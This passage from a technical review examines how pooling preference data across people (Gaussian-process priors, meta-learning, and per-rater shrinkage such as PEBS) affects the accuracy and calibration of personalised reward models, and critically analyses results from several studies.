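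The gain in overall accuracy was smaller than this may suggest. In the plotted results, the models' predictions differed in at most about 15% of cases, and the learned prior was right in at most about 80% of those. Because exactly one model is right when their predictions differ on a choice between two sounds, the learned prior raised accuracy by at most about 9 percentage points (12% of predictions gained and 3% lost). The predictions differed less often as the listener made more comparisons.

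Encouragingly, 13 or 17 people were enough, even though most of the large gains with measured values came from hundreds or thousands of tasks. But each of these people had made hundreds of comparisons, and listeners probably agree more about distorted speech than users do about chatbot answers. EM also estimated the covariance along with the mean, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the mean. Nor can it show whether partial pooling beats complete pooling, because it didn't include a single model for all listeners.

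### A consensus plus personal deviations

Other GP studies do include that comparison. Peters and Ketter (2013), in *Towards autonomous decision-making*, had 80 American adults each make ten choices between pairs of electricity tariffs, and kept the data of the 58 who passed attention checks and took at least three minutes. In their model, a person's reward function is the sum of a GP for their population segment and a GP for their personal deviations. EM produces a single best estimate of each segment's function, which serves as the prior mean for the segment's members. The same procedure also estimates from the choices which segment each person probably belongs to.

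With very few choices per person, this model was about as accurate as one GP for everyone, and from about three or four choices per person it was significantly better. Separate GPs for each person did worse than guessing when they had fewer than three choices. The shrinkage formula predicts this pattern. The results were almost the same with two segments as with five.

Simpson and Gurevych use a consensus function t that applies to everyone, plus several shared patterns of taste:

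r(person, item) = t(item) + Σ w_c(person) v_c(item).

Each pattern v_c is a function of the item, such as a liking for oily fish, and w_c is how strongly the person shares it. The consensus function, the patterns and the weights all have GP priors. In one experiment, Simpson and Gurevych converted people's rankings of kinds of sushi into pairs. The table gives the accuracy of four models on held-out pairs, with 100 people in the first two columns and 5,000 in the last. None of the models used information about the people, such as age or region.

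| | 5 pairs per person, 10 kinds | 20 pairs per person, 10 kinds | 10 pairs per person, 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GP for everyone | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Separate GP for each person | 67% | 83% | 75% |
| Shared patterns, no consensus | 68% | 84% | 76% |
| Shared patterns and consensus | 70% | 85% | 78% |

Most of the improvement over a single GP came from modeling each person's preferences individually. The consensus function added only one or two points, though the model without it still pooled information across people through the shared patterns. Tastes in sushi vary a lot, so the average preference is a poor predictor of any one person's.

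The consensus mattered more in a second experiment, whose data were closer to language-model data. Crowd workers had judged which of two arguments from online debates was more convincing. Simpson and Gurevych trained on 31 combinations of topic and side and predicted workers' choices on the one left out. The full model was 72% accurate, compared with 71% for a single GP for all workers and 68% for the model without the consensus function. For workers with more than 50 training pairs, the model was 74% accurate with or without the consensus, so the shared mean helped those with little data, as the theory predicts.

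Although the full model was more accurate, its probabilities were slightly worse. Its cross-entropy across all workers was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for the single GP. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the choices people make, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### From marketing studies to neural reward models

Marketing researchers often put the same choice questions to many consumers. According to Peters and Ketter, early methods estimated preferences only for the population as a whole, and later ones allowed for differences between consumers. A hierarchical Bayes choice model does this by giving each consumer a set of weights on a product's features, such as a tariff's price and share of renewable energy. The product's utility to that consumer is the weighted sum of its features. The weights vary between consumers according to a normal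 distribution, and the analyst estimates its mean and covariance from everyone's choices.

This is already a GP with a learned prior mean. Let φ(x) be the features of item x, and let a person's weights w be normal with mean w̄ and covariance S. The reward φ(x)ᵀw is then a GP with

mean φ(x)ᵀw̄ and kernel φ(x)ᵀSφ(x′).

Birlutiu and colleagues point out this equivalence between GPs and linear models with normally distributed weights. Statisticians call φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) a linear kernel, and S generalises it by letting tastes vary more for some features than for others.

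The same algebra applies to a neural reward model. Its last layer, the reward head, usually computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract from the text. If those layers are fixed and each person has a separate head with a normal prior on its weights, each person's reward function is a draw from a GP with a linear kernel.

For example, suppose the features are accuracy and brevity. Everyone gives accuracy a weight of 2, while the weight on brevity varies between people with mean 0 and variance 1. If answer A is half a unit more accurate than B and one unit briefer, the gap between them has mean 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1 and variance 1, as in the earlier example. Three choices of B then move the most probable weight on brevity from 0 to −1.29. If two answers are equally accurate and one is a unit briefer, the model now gives only a 22% chance that this person will choose the briefer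 one. Its predictions for answers of equal length don't change, because it attributes the unexpected choices entirely to brevity, the only feature whose weight varies between people.

Developers can apply such a prior without any GP software. If S is s² times the identity matrix, the most probable personal head minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus

‖w − w̄‖² / (2s²).

This amounts to starting from the shared head and penalising movement away from it. Ordinary weight decay penalises distance from zero, so for a personal head it corresponds to a zero prior mean. A complete pooled reward model can also serve as the prior mean, with a GP of any kernel modelling each person's deviation from it. None of the GP studies above used a neural reward model this way, so its usefulness there is inferred from the algebra.

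A pooled reward model only approximates the average of people's reward functions, because it is trained to match the overall share of people who choose each answer. Suppose the reward gap between two answers varies across people with mean 1 and variance 1. Then 70% of people's choices favor the answer with the higher average reward, and the pooled model learns a gap of 0.83 instead of 1. The more people disagree, the more the model understates the average gap. Estimating the shared mean together with each person's deviation from it, as EM does, reduces this bias.

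The equivalence also depends on fixed features. If the features learned from pooled data don't represent something only a minority cares about, no personal head can recover it, and the linear kernel gives that difference zero prior variance. Retraining the earlier layers for each person could recover the missing feature, but the result would no longer be a GP with this kernel.

S is harder to estimate than w̄. For a head with 4,096 features, w̄ has 4,096 entries and S has about 8.4 million distinct ones. Ten comparisons from each of a few hundred people aren't enough to estimate every entry of S, so a developer would have to restrict it, for example to a single variance or to a few shared patterns like those of Simpson and Gurevych.

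## Does pooling across people and tasks make reward models more accurate?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the higher reward to the response the person chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the responses, so errors in the level or scale of its rewards don't affect it. On real people's judgements of chatbot answers, the best partial-pooling methods have been only one or two percentage points more accurate than a single model for everyone. With simulated users whose tastes conflict, the gain has reached 20 points or more.

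### A starting point that acts as a prior mean

Few of these methods use a GP. Many use meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the tasks share a set of starting parameters θ. For each earlier task, the algorithm takes one or a few gradient steps from θ on part of the task's data. It then measures the adapted model's loss on the rest of the data and moves θ to reduce that loss. Training on a new task starts from the final θ.

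Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, show that this is a form of empirical Bayes. The starting parameters act as the prior mean, and stopping after a few steps shrinks the estimates towards it. The match is exact for linear regression with squared error, where k gradient steps from θ give the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on θ. That prior's covariance depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs.

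The case of one number per task shows how this works. Let the loss be half the average squared distance from a task's observations, and let d be their average. Each step of size α closes a fraction α of the remaining distance to d, so after k steps the estimate is

(1 − (1 − α)ᵏ)·d + (1 − α)ᵏ·θ.

With α = 0.2, three steps give the task's own data a weight of 49%, and ten steps give it 89%. Taking more steps is therefore like assuming a larger between-task variance.

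Unlike the shrinkage weight ω, this weight doesn't depend on how many observations the task has. In the earlier three-task example, the best weight was 20% for the task with one observation and 80% for the task with sixteen, but three steps give 49% for both. If the same holds for reward models, a developer who takes the same number of steps for everyone will shrink too little for people with few judgements and too much for people with many.

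Gradient steps also produce a single set of parameters, with no posterior variance. Two people can end up with the same reward function, one after two judgements and the other after two hundred, and the result doesn't show which is more reliable. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) obtains a variance with little computation by applying Laplace's method to only the last layer of a trained reward model. The paper uses this variance to decide which comparisons to request and doesn't pool data across people, but a developer could probably apply the same calculation after adapting a shared model to one person.

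### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply MAML to reward models and treat each person as a task. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, takes the features that an existing reward model extracts from a prompt x and a response y. Trainable base reward functions φₖ, which everyone shares, turn these features into scores. Person i's reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

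rᵢ(x, y) = Σ wᵢₖ φₖ(x, y).

Training has two nested loops:

1. The inner loop starts from shared weights w₀ and takes one gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss, using a tenth of the person's training comparisons. The result is that person's weights.
2. The outer loop measures the loss of those weights on the other nine tenths, and uses it to update both w₀ and the base functions.

A new person's weights come from one or a few steps from w₀ on that person's own comparisons.

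Cai and colleagues use only two base functions. Doubling both weights doesn't change a ranking, so in this model people's rankings can differ along only one dimension. Adding more base functions brought no noticeable gain.

The outer loop gives more weight to people whom the model fits badly. It multiplies each person's loss L by the logistic function of (L − c)/0.5, where c is a threshold that about half the people in a training batch exceed. Someone whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and someone whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. The shared starting point therefore leans towards people who are hard to fit, whereas a GP's prior mean is a population average. Cai and colleagues also tried emphasising these people more, by raising the threshold so that only the hardest tenth exceeded it, but accuracy was lower even for the worst-served people.

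Cai and colleagues tested the method on two data sets. PRISM contains people's judgements of answers in conversations with language models, with about six conversations from each of the 1,287 people who had enough data. Reddit TLDR contains choices between two summaries of a post, with about 3,750 choices from each of 40 people. In both cases, half the people supplied the training data and the other half were new. They reserved half of each person's data for testing. To make the Reddit data scarce, they kept only 100 or 150 comparisons from each training person and 50 from each new one. The table shows accuracy on new people, averaged over 20 random splits.

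| | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons | Reddit, 150 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled Bradley–Terry model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older features | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Across everyone in PRISM, new or not, Meta Reward Modeling scored 65.3% and the pooled model scored 64.4%. Nearly half of this small gain may come from better features, because Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9% with the older features that most of the competing models apparently used.

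The shared starting point matters more than this comparison suggests. Partial pooling did best on PRISM, with 64.8% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues fitted each person's weights separately, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model's accuracy. Removing the extra weight on hard-to-fit people lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Even the separately fitted weights relied on base functions learned from everyone. *EXACT* (2026) reports results for ten PRISM users, each with a separate reward model fitted to about 20 comparisons. Average accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 58.9%, depending on the underlying language model.

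Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy on PRISM averaged only 38% for the tenth of people with the lowest scores and 53% for the lowest half. The 38% is below chance, but luck could explain both averages. According to *EXACT*, PRISM has about 19.5 comparisons per person, which would leave about ten for testing. If the model were tested on ten comparisons per person and had a 65% chance of being right on each, the tenth of people with the lowest scores would still average 37%, and the lowest half would average 53%. Ten test comparisons per person are too few to tell whether the model really predicts some people's preferences badly.

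### Why several personalised models do no better than a pooled one

The three competing methods in the table differ in how they represent a person. VPL (variational preference learning) uses a neural network to compress the person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL represents the person as a mixture of a few prototype tastes. Like Meta Reward Modeling, LoRe uses a weighted sum of base reward functions, but it fits each person's weights separately.

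*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods fail to beat the pooled model on PRISM partly because they estimate each person's tastes in isolation. With a few conversations per person, such estimates are mostly noise. LoRe's accuracy of 63.1% matches that of Meta Reward Modeling when the latter's shared starting point is removed. When feedback is sparse, VPL's summary of a person can also end up containing no information about that person. VPL then behaves like a pooled model, which would explain why its accuracy on PRISM is almost the same as the pooled model's.

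Personalisation may also add little accuracy. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, point out that it can at most close the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of people's own choices. In their version of the Reddit data, the majority vote matched each of the five most active annotators on 81% to 87% of comparisons. Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%, so even a perfect personalised model could beat the majority vote by only 3 to 9 percentage points.

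Pooled models, too, seem to be limited to low accuracy on PRISM. In *P-GenRM* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned reward model scored 63.3% on PRISM with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% with 70 billion. On Chatbot Arena, another collection of human choices, the larger model raised accuracy from 67.2% to 71.1%. The remaining errors on PRISM probably come from inconsistent choices or from personal tastes that no pooled model can capture, but these results don't show how much each contributes.

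The ranking of the methods also varies between comparisons. When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller language model on PRISM, PAL, which had come last in the other comparison, scored highest at 60.8%, followed by the pooled model at 60.1%, LoRe at 60.0% and VPL at 59.2%. Differences of a point or so may therefore reflect how researchers implement a method as much as how it pools.

Lee and colleagues' own method scored 61.8%. It represents each person as a normal distribution over positions in a shared space of tastes. Each comparison contributes in proportion to its estimated precision, and the distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate. During training, a learned prior with several peaks, one for each shared taste, keeps each person's distribution close to tastes common in the population. Replacing this prior with a standard normal reduced accuracy to 60.2%, about the same as the pooled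 model. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a learned prior mean with a zero mean, although it also changed the prior's spread and shape. The method's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when a new person had supplied only one comparison.

### When people's tastes conflict

Partial pooling helps much more when people disagree strongly. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared reward models on simulated users who judge answers by different criteria. On the UF-P-2 benchmark, the pooled model and VPL both scored about 50%, while Meta Reward Modeling scored 70% to 71%. On two other simulated benchmarks, Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 1 to 9 points.

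Since the pooled model did no better than chance on UF-P-2, a learned prior mean could probably help little there. The 20-point gain more likely came from the shared base functions, which capture how people differ. In GP terms, the benefit would come from a learned kernel rather than a learned mean, though this is an inference from the results.

An experiment by Barreto and colleagues supports this interpretation. They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Refitting the last layer of a pooled model to ten comparisons from a new user did not improve its accuracy. When training had distinguished between raters, ten comparisons were enough for about 70% accuracy. The features learned from pooled data evidently left out much of what the users disagreed about.

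Wang, Zhao and colleagues' own method scored 74% to 75% on UF-P-2. It starts from shared weights and makes one small update for each of the person's comparisons, raising the rewards of responses similar to the chosen one and lowering the rewards of responses similar to the rejected one. In their simplified analysis, the resulting reward has the same form as the GP solution m + Kβ, with the shared model's reward as m and the similarity between responses as K. But the GP formula for β subtracts the wins that the model already predicts, whereas here β is proportional to wins minus losses, so a predictable choice changes the rewards as much as a surprising one.

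These gains are probably larger than developers should expect with real people, because simulated users never contradict themselves and researchers can choose how much the users disagree with one another.

### Learning a person's tastes from examples in the prompt

A reward model can also adapt to a person without changing its parameters, by taking the person's earlier comparisons as part of its input. But such models may make little use of which response the person chose. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the earlier comparisons, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten comparisons from each simulated user, and both models predicted the user's other choices no better than chance.

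Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer on many people's comparisons to infer a new person's reward function from a few examples. They prove that with choices alone, the transformer's predictions for some people stay wrong however many examples it receives.

The proof concerns a simplified single-layer transformer, which averages the person's choices and applies a fixed linear formula to the result. As a preference gets stronger, the average choice levels off near certainty, so no linear formula can recover the reward for everyone. But if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the features are known, logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough varied comparisons. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they blame the lack of information in the choices themselves.

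Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard psychological model they use, if each choice is coded as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average response time equals twice the reward gap. Response times therefore make comparisons more like the measured values that GP regression uses.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 42 people who chose between pairs of food gambles. Using choices alone, accuracy was 58.1% with 4 examples from people outside the training group, 62.5% with 8 and 63.1% with 16. Adding response times raised these figures to 60.5%, 66.7% and 70.5%. They didn't include a pooled model, so the experiment doesn't establish how much adapting to each person helped.

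### A supplied prior mean in robotics

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) use a prior mean more directly. They split a robot's reward into a known prior reward r⁰ and a correction r′, which a neural network learns from people's comparisons. They treat r⁰ as the mean of a normal prior, which leads to the same kind of squared penalty as for personal reward heads. In practice, they replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the size of the correction.

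The prior reward is either a simple hand-written formula (such as the negative distance from the gripper to the object), code that GPT-5 writes from a description of the task, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. None of these comes from averaging related tasks, so the experiments test whether a good prior mean reduces the feedback needed, but not whether pooling can produce one. They measure how well the robot performs its task, not how accurately the model ranks responses.

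Across eight simulated tasks, the method learned faster than PEBBLE, a similar system without a prior reward. When Cao and colleagues cut the feedback from 50 comparisons per round to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with a hand-written or GPT-5 prior stayed at 85% or higher. In a button-pressing task where a tenth of the preferences were wrong, the hand-written prior raised the success rate from 16% to 99%. Five volunteers supplied 400 real comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot again learned faster with the prior.

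The method even worked when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the prior reward. The network that learns the correction receives the prior reward as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. A GP whose kernel doesn't depend on the prior reward can't learn this, and would have to correct a reversed mean region by region.

### How many people or tasks the studies pooled

Most of these studies used one fixed population and didn't test how its size affects accuracy.

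| Study | Number pooled | Effect of that number tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | About 640 people | No |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit | 20 people | No |
| Dong and colleagues | 5 to 8 people per data set | No |
| Sun and colleagues, food choices | Fewer than 42 people | No |
| Cao and colleagues | None; each task had its own supplied prior | No |
| Barreto and colleagues | A varying number of simulated raters | Yes |

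Lee and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from each new person between one and nine, but not the number of people in the training data. Barreto and colleagues found that their personalised model improved with more raters. Its advantage over a pooled model was larger when the raters disagreed more, and thirty comparisons were enough to adapt it to a new user. But these users were simulated, so the effect of pooling more real people remains largely untested.

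The two data sets in the Meta Reward Modeling study don't establish how the number of people in the training data affects the gain over the pooled model. With the older features, the gain for new people was 0.7 points on PRISM, which had about 640 training people, and 1.2 to 1.3 points on Reddit, which had only 20. But the Reddit data also had far more comparisons per person and a different kind of judgement.

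Pooling matters less when there is plenty of data per person. Dong and colleagues had thousands of comparisons from each of a handful of users, and found that a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. The best method that shared information between users improved on it by up to 6%. Some personalised models did up to 20% worse on general tests of safety and reasoning.

All the language-model studies treat each person as a task. None tests whether a reward model for a new domain, such as medical advice, can start from an average over other domains.

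## Does pooling make reward scores better calibrated?

Pooling across people makes reward models only slightly better at picking the response a person prefers, but it improves the scores themselves more. When people rate answers from 0 to 100, some are generous and others are harsh, so a model that accounts for each rater's habits can predict their ratings more accurately. In the most direct test so far, *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) cut the error in predicted ratings by 6% to 9%. There is much less evidence on whether pooling improves predicted probabilities or gives intervals that contain a person's true reward as often as they should.

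### A slope and an offset for each rater

PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It leaves the reward model unchanged and learns to translate the model's reward r for a response into the score that rater j will give it:

score = αⱼ r + βⱼ + noise.

The offset βⱼ measures how generous the rater is. The slope αⱼ is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. Each rater is a task whose function is a straight line, and the average line plays the part of the prior mean. The calculation has four steps:

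1. Fit a line to each rater's own ratings by ordinary least squares. With n ratings and noise variance σ², the slope has sampling variance σ²/(n × the variance of the rewards that rater's responses received). If the rewards are centred for each rater, the offset has sampling variance σ²/n.
2. Estimate the between-rater variance of the slopes in the usual way, as the variance of the fitted slopes minus their average sampling variance (or zero if that is negative). Do the same for the offsets.
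3. Average the slopes over raters, and likewise the offsets, weighting each by 1/V, the inverse of its sampling variance.
4. Move each rater's slope and offset towards those averages, using the usual weight ω = τ²/(τ² + V) for the rater's own estimate.

Raj shrinks slopes and offsets separately, because across raters the two have a correlation of only 0.09.

The third step uses weights of 1/V, whereas generalised least squares would use 1/(τ² + V). In the earlier three-task example, this changes the shared mean from 6.33 to 7.19, the same value that complete pooling gives. PRISM's raters supplied between 6 and 144 ratings each, so the "population" line is weighted towards the people who rated most. With so many raters, this probably does little harm unless prolific raters are also unusually generous or harsh.

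For PRISM, Raj estimates a between-rater variance of 115.7 for the offsets, so raters typically differ from the average by about 11 points. The residual standard deviation is 23.5 points, which gives these weights:

| Ratings from the person | Sampling variance of the offset | Weight on the person's own offset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 184 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 92 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 23 | 0.83 |

If someone's six ratings run 20 points above the average line, PEBS estimates that the person is about 11 points more generous than average. The weight on a person's own ratings reaches one half at about five ratings, compared with 170 attempts in the baseball example, because raters differ in generosity far more, relative to the noise, than hitters differ in skill.

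Slopes are harder to learn. For the raters with the least data, the slope's sampling variance is about four times the between-rater variance, so the slope estimated from a rater's own data gets a weight of about 0.2.

### What it gains on PRISM

The reward model was a 7-billion-parameter language model that Raj had fine-tuned on pooled PRISM preferences. The calibration test used the 1,394 people with at least six ratings. It split each person's ratings into five parts and predicted each part from the other four.

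| Method | Root-mean-square error, in points | Change from the pooled line |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
| Shrunk line for each rater | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater their own line. Shrinkage lowers the error by about another 1.5 points and beats the separate lines for 77% of raters. The remaining error is 23 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as a rater's own scores scatter around their line, so no choice of slopes and offsets could reduce it much further. Based on Raj's variances, offsets would cut the error by only about 9% even with unlimited ratings from every rater.

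The 8.58% also somewhat overstates the gain, because random splitting puts ratings from the same conversation into both the fitting data and the test data. If a conversation went badly, all its ratings may be low, and the fitted offset captures that. When Raj tested on each person's most recent fifth of ratings, the gain was 7.55%, and with whole conversations held out it was 5.88%. The 5.88% is the best guide to deployment, where the model scores new conversations. In that same test, P-GenRM, which groups users around learned prototypes, gained 8.13%, but it needs extra computation when it is used.

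Most of these people had also supplied training data for the reward model, which probably explains why it picked the preferred response 68.3% of the time for this group but only 64.0% for people outside its training data. The gain from slopes depends on the quality of the rewards, so it could be smaller for new users.

Estimating the between-rater variance of the slopes, which can be a problem with few tasks, adds little error here. In simulations matched to PRISM, it raised the expected squared error of the slope estimates by about 0.2% with 1,394 raters and by about 4% with 100.

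### How many ratings a person has to give

With no ratings from a person, PEBS uses the population line. Raj found that PEBS did worse than that line at around three ratings per person and better from five onwards. Lines fitted separately to each person needed 20 ratings to match the population line. These results favor using the population line until a person has given five ratings, then switching to PEBS.

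The loss near three ratings can't be due only to the trade-off between bias and variance in ω, which is Raj's explanation. With correct variances, the shrunk estimate has a lower expected error than the population average for any number of ratings, because ωV is always below τ². The slope is a more likely cause. If the model gave a rater's three responses nearly equal rewards, the fitted slope can be extremely large, and a few such slopes can distort the estimated variance for everyone. A developer with only two or three ratings per person might therefore do better to shrink the offset and leave the slope at the population value. This is an inference, and the threshold of five comes from one data set.

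PEBS made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 people, or 28.1%. Raj describes them as the price of shrinkage, which can be wrong for the rare person whose habits really are extreme, and recommends an audit of minority raters. But the comparison is with the single pooled line, and extreme raters are the ones whom that line serves worst. On the formulas, the expected losers are people close to the average. The population line already suits them, and PEBS adds noise from their own few ratings. For offsets alone, PEBS should do worse than the pooled line for anyone within

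√((1 − ω)/(2 − ω))

between-rater standard deviations of the mean. If offsets are normally distributed, that is 29% of people with 24 ratings each and 42% of people with six. So a share of 28.1% is about what the method should produce when it works as intended. Extreme raters do lose something from shrinkage, but they lose it relative to a line fitted to their own ratings.

### Other data and other models

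The closest replication is on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The error there fell by 9.66%. Among authors in OASST2, an open collection of conversations, it fell by only 1.21%, and the drop was not significant in one of two tests. Raj also tried three reward models on both PRISM and PluriHarms, and all six combinations showed a gain.

In a different setting, the method failed badly with some models. HelpSteer2 has scores for five attributes of each answer, such as coherence and verbosity, but doesn't identify the people who gave them. Raj therefore treated the five attributes as if they were five raters, and trained several language models to predict coherence. Shrinkage reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with the similarly built Yi-1.5-34B. When Raj trained the same models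 on verbosity instead, shrinkage reduced the error on coherence by about 42% for all of them.

Raj concludes that coherence training interacts badly with these architectures, but the results also fit a simpler pattern, in which models usually got worse on the attribute they had been trained on. This happened in six of the eight cases across both kinds of training, including all four models trained on verbosity, Phi-3 among them. An analyst could also have predicted which of the five "raters" would differ from the rest, and five tasks are very few for estimating a variance. The predictions of the two failing models barely varied from answer to answer, which makes any fitted slope unreliable. These problems are a reason not to apply the formula to whatever groups a data set happens to contain, though they don't bear directly on pooling across people.

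A developer can use a small pilot to forecast the gain from shrinkage before fitting anything. In the one-number model, the expected squared error is τ² for the pooled estimate and ωV for the shrunk estimate, so shrinkage reduces it by τ² − ωV = ωτ². Raj adds up this quantity for slopes and offsets. The forecast gain for PRISM was 8.43%, and the observed gain was 8.58%. Forecasts for three other collections of ratings were also within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gains.

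On MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, the forecast gain from calibration was 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the gap to the assumption that effects are normally distributed. Scores can't go above the top of the scale, so a rater's generosity can't add a constant to all of them. A lot of human feedback comes as stars or five-point grades, and for such data the normal model's forecast is not a reliable way to decide whether to calibrate.

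### Why rankings stay the same

Multiplying all of one rater's rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change their order. Calibrating rewards this way therefore doesn't affect which response the model ranks first for that person, whether it compares two or a hundred. In Raj's data, one person in 1,394 ended up with a slightly negative slope, which reverses the order, and accuracy was 68.34% with and without shrinkage.

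The result holds for one rater at a time, but offsets matter when different people rated different answers. Suppose a rater who is 10 points harsher than average gives answer A a 60, and one who is 10 points more generous than average gives answer B a 70. Correcting for the offsets raises A to 70 and lowers B to 60, which reverses their order. Offsets also matter when a developer uses an absolute cut-off, such as showing only answers that a given user would rate above 50.

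Nearly all of the gain on PRISM comes from offsets. Shrinking offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrinking slopes alone by 0.74%. The offset gain remained when Raj shuffled the rewards, since it requires only a person's typical score and no information about the responses. On PluriHarms, either correction alone made the predictions worse, and only the two together helped. The forecasting formula doesn't predict this, because it adds a positive gain for each part.

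### Does the gain reach preference probabilities?

Raj reports that calibration also lowered the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons by 5.7%, but the loss on the median comparison hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to hard pairs from a minority of users with atypical offsets.

That account doesn't fit the model. The Bradley–Terry probability depends on the difference between two calibrated scores, which for a single rater is

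(αr(A) + β) − (αr(B) + β) = α(r(A) − r(B)).

If the same person gave both scores in a pair, their offset cancels in the difference, so the whole 5.7% must come from slopes. Unusual offsets are also a poor sign of unusual slopes, given the correlation of 0.09.

Slopes can produce the uneven pattern that Raj found. Suppose the calibrated gap is 2, so the model gives the higher-scored response an 88% chance of being preferred. Halving the slope lowers that to 73%. The loss then rises by 0.19 when the rater prefers that response and falls by 0.81 when the rater prefers the other, so the change reduces the average loss if raters prefer the other response more than about 19% of the time. The reward model was wrong on 32% of pairs. Lowering its confidence for the raters it fits worst could easily reduce the average loss while leaving most comparisons almost unchanged.

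The paper doesn't specify how the calculation converted points into log-odds, and how much the 5.7% matters depends on that conversion. If the calculation treated points directly as log-odds, a five-point gap on the 100-point scale would mean 99.3% certainty, and almost any reduction in the slopes would seem to improve calibration.

A slope learned from ratings may also be the wrong multiplier for predicting choices. A rater who uses the whole scale might have a slope of 20 and a noise level of 20, while one who uses a narrow band might have 5 for both. They would choose between two answers equally consistently, but PEBS would give the first rater reward gaps four times as large. For choice probabilities, the quantity to estimate and shrink is each rater's slope divided by their noise level.

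Raj gives two further reasons to think that calibration helps in training. The first is an experiment that relabelled preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new language models on the new labels. Accuracy for new users rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But a correction that preserves each rater's ranking can't change which response in a pair scores higher for that rater, so the uncorrected reward model should have produced the same labels. The gain may come from replacing inconsistent human labels with a model's more consistent ones.

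The second is a reinforcement learning run in which the uncorrected reward led to collapse and the shrunk reward did not. When training penalizes moving away from the starting model, halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a run with a stronger penalty would be the natural control.

### Probability calibration in Bayesian reward models

Other recent work approaches probabilities by estimating the reward model's uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives a single reward with no measure of uncertainty. Its training data also record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win. The usual remedies are to train several models and measure their disagreement, or to put a prior on the last layer's weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*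 (2026) goes further by using separate sources of randomness for ambiguity in people's preferences and for the model's own uncertainty.

The broadest comparison is *RewardUQ* (2026), which tests two kinds of ensemble, random dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. It measures expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For the two model sizes examined in detail, every method had an error below 0.1. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method.

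*RewardUQ* also reports errors below 0.01 for the upper and lower bounds on each probability. But the measure penalises only bounds that are too tight, so bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly.

Two details of this study matter for pooling. First, preference comparisons don't determine the overall level of rewards, so the members of an ensemble can drift apart by meaningless constants. Unless training holds the rewards near zero, this drift looks like uncertainty. Second, the Bayesian last layer has a prior mean of zero, and all the data go into one model for everyone. The study therefore can't show how the probabilities would change if each person had a separate last layer with a shared, learned mean.

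*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) comes closer to the case of a few judgements per person. Its model takes up to 16 example comparisons and returns a distribution over the probability that one response beats another. The distribution is centred on the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, and a second output sets how narrow it is. During training, a penalty keeps the distribution close to uniform and weakens as the number of examples grows.

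Hong and colleagues tested calibration by reversing a varying share of the examples in a set of moral dilemmas and checking whether their model's preferences shifted in proportion. Its calibration error was lower than that of a language model prompted to act as a judge. Hong's model does pool many sets of examples, but the sets came from one general collection of preferences and not from identifiable people.

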